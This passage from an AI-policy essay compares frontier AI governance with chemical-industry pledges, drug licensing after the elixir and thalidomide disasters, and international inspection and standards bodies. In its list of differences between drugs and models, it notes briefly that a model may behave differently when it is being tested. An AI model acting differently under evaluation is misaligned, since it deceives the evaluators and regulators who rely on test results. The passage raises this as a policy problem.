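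Later research is more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in 2013 that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent. In a separate study, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion can damage the company's own plant and kill its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours.

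If that explanation is right, AI companies should be better at preventing failures that hurt themselves than ones that hurt strangers. A developer has strong reasons of its own to stop people from stealing its weights, but weaker ones to find out whether its model would help a customer attack a hospital.

The comparison has limits. Responsible Care covered many companies making different products, while frontier AI has only a handful of companies, which watch one another closely. A frontier developer's name is also better known than that of most chemical manufacturers, so a scandal might harm it more. On the other hand, King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect only because a 1986 law had forced companies to report their toxic releases. Nobody has comparable data on dangerous behaviour by AI models, so a failed pledge in AI could go unnoticed for longer.

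### What licensing did for medicines

Medicines are the best-known case of compulsory testing before release. In 1937, an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than a hundred people died. The company hadn't tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol. Officials could punish the company for the false label, but not for failing to test the product. The FTC would be in much the same position today if an AI company openly skipped its tests.

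In 1938, Congress passed a law that required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Two decades later, a West German company began selling thalidomide as an over-the-counter sedative, and more than 10,000 babies around the world were born with severe defects. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence and never approved the drug.

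Even so, the American company had given thalidomide tablets to more than a thousand doctors for "investigational" use, and at least 17 American children were affected. In 1962, Congress tightened the rules on drug trials and required companies to prove that their drugs work. AI laws that apply only at release could leave a similar gap, since a company may use a model internally for weeks beforehand.

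Licensing can also delay useful products or keep them off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 rules had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. Other economists thought this overstated the effect, because Britain also had fewer new drugs in those years without the same rules. Still, people can die when a useful drug is delayed, and the same could be true of a useful AI model. Reviews were slow partly because the FDA had too few reviewers, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that allow it to hire more. A similar fee could help with the shortage of AI evaluators, though it would make the regulator depend on the industry for some of its money.

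A drug is much easier to license than a frontier model:

- A drug has a stated purpose and a known dose. A general-purpose model has millions of uses, and its developer can't list them all.
- Trials measure outcomes in patients. Evaluators have to infer from simulated tasks whether a model would contribute to a catastrophe.
- A pill doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial. A model may.
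- Drug reviews often take most of a year. Frontier developers bring out several models in that time.

A licensing law for AI would therefore make companies wait for a verdict that evaluators can't yet give with much confidence. This is a good reason to start with compulsory tests and evidence, plus a power to block a release in serious cases, and to leave full licensing until the tests are better. The opposing argument, which has some truth to it, is that regulators learned to test drugs largely because the law made companies produce the evidence. But drug regulators had the chance to learn from their early mistakes, and an AI regulator might not.

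### Duties between states

A national law does not cover developers that neither build nor sell in the country. A company can also keep a product out of a market to avoid its rules. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next image-capable open-weight models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Withholding a model protects a country's residents from only some of its risks. A criminal abroad could still use it to attack a European hospital, and a virus made elsewhere with its help could spread to Europe.

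Countries can be in the same position as the companies in the two-company game. A government that makes its developers test thoroughly may worry that another country will pull ahead. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 relied on this argument. The plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" and called for a hands-off policy, mainly to stay ahead of China.

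Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that the United States could sensibly start by itself. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models, and may steal American methods, so slower American progress would also slow China. The United States would therefore lose less by acting alone than it would in the simple game. How much less depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American work, which is hard for outsiders to measure. Amodei would protect the American lead with controls on chip exports and better security against theft.

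A lasting solution would still need some agreement between states. The September Call, as published by the President of Finland, asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. It doesn't ask for the institution to have the power to stop a company. States would have to agree on the thresholds first, and they have made no visible progress on that since Seoul.

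The International Atomic Energy Agency is an obvious precedent for AI inspection. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, count the material and report if a country may be hiding some. This works partly because uranium is hard to produce and move secretly. Inspectors could count large collections of AI chips in a similar way, but a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in hours. Nuclear inspection also depends on each country's consent. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

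Drug testing is a more modest precedent. Since 1990, regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan have written common guidelines for testing new drugs, and China's regulator joined them in 2017. Each country still decides which drugs to approve. A similar body for AI could agree on methods of testing models for hacking ability, and national regulators could enforce those methods. This would not require a new treaty, but more countries would need a regulator with enforcement powers.

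Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, said of the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that the effort "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad version could make things worse. According to Thesis9, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency to seek international limits but has warned that waiting for the summit in November 2027 would be too slow. The United States and China have taken a smaller step. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House moves to set up a hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other.
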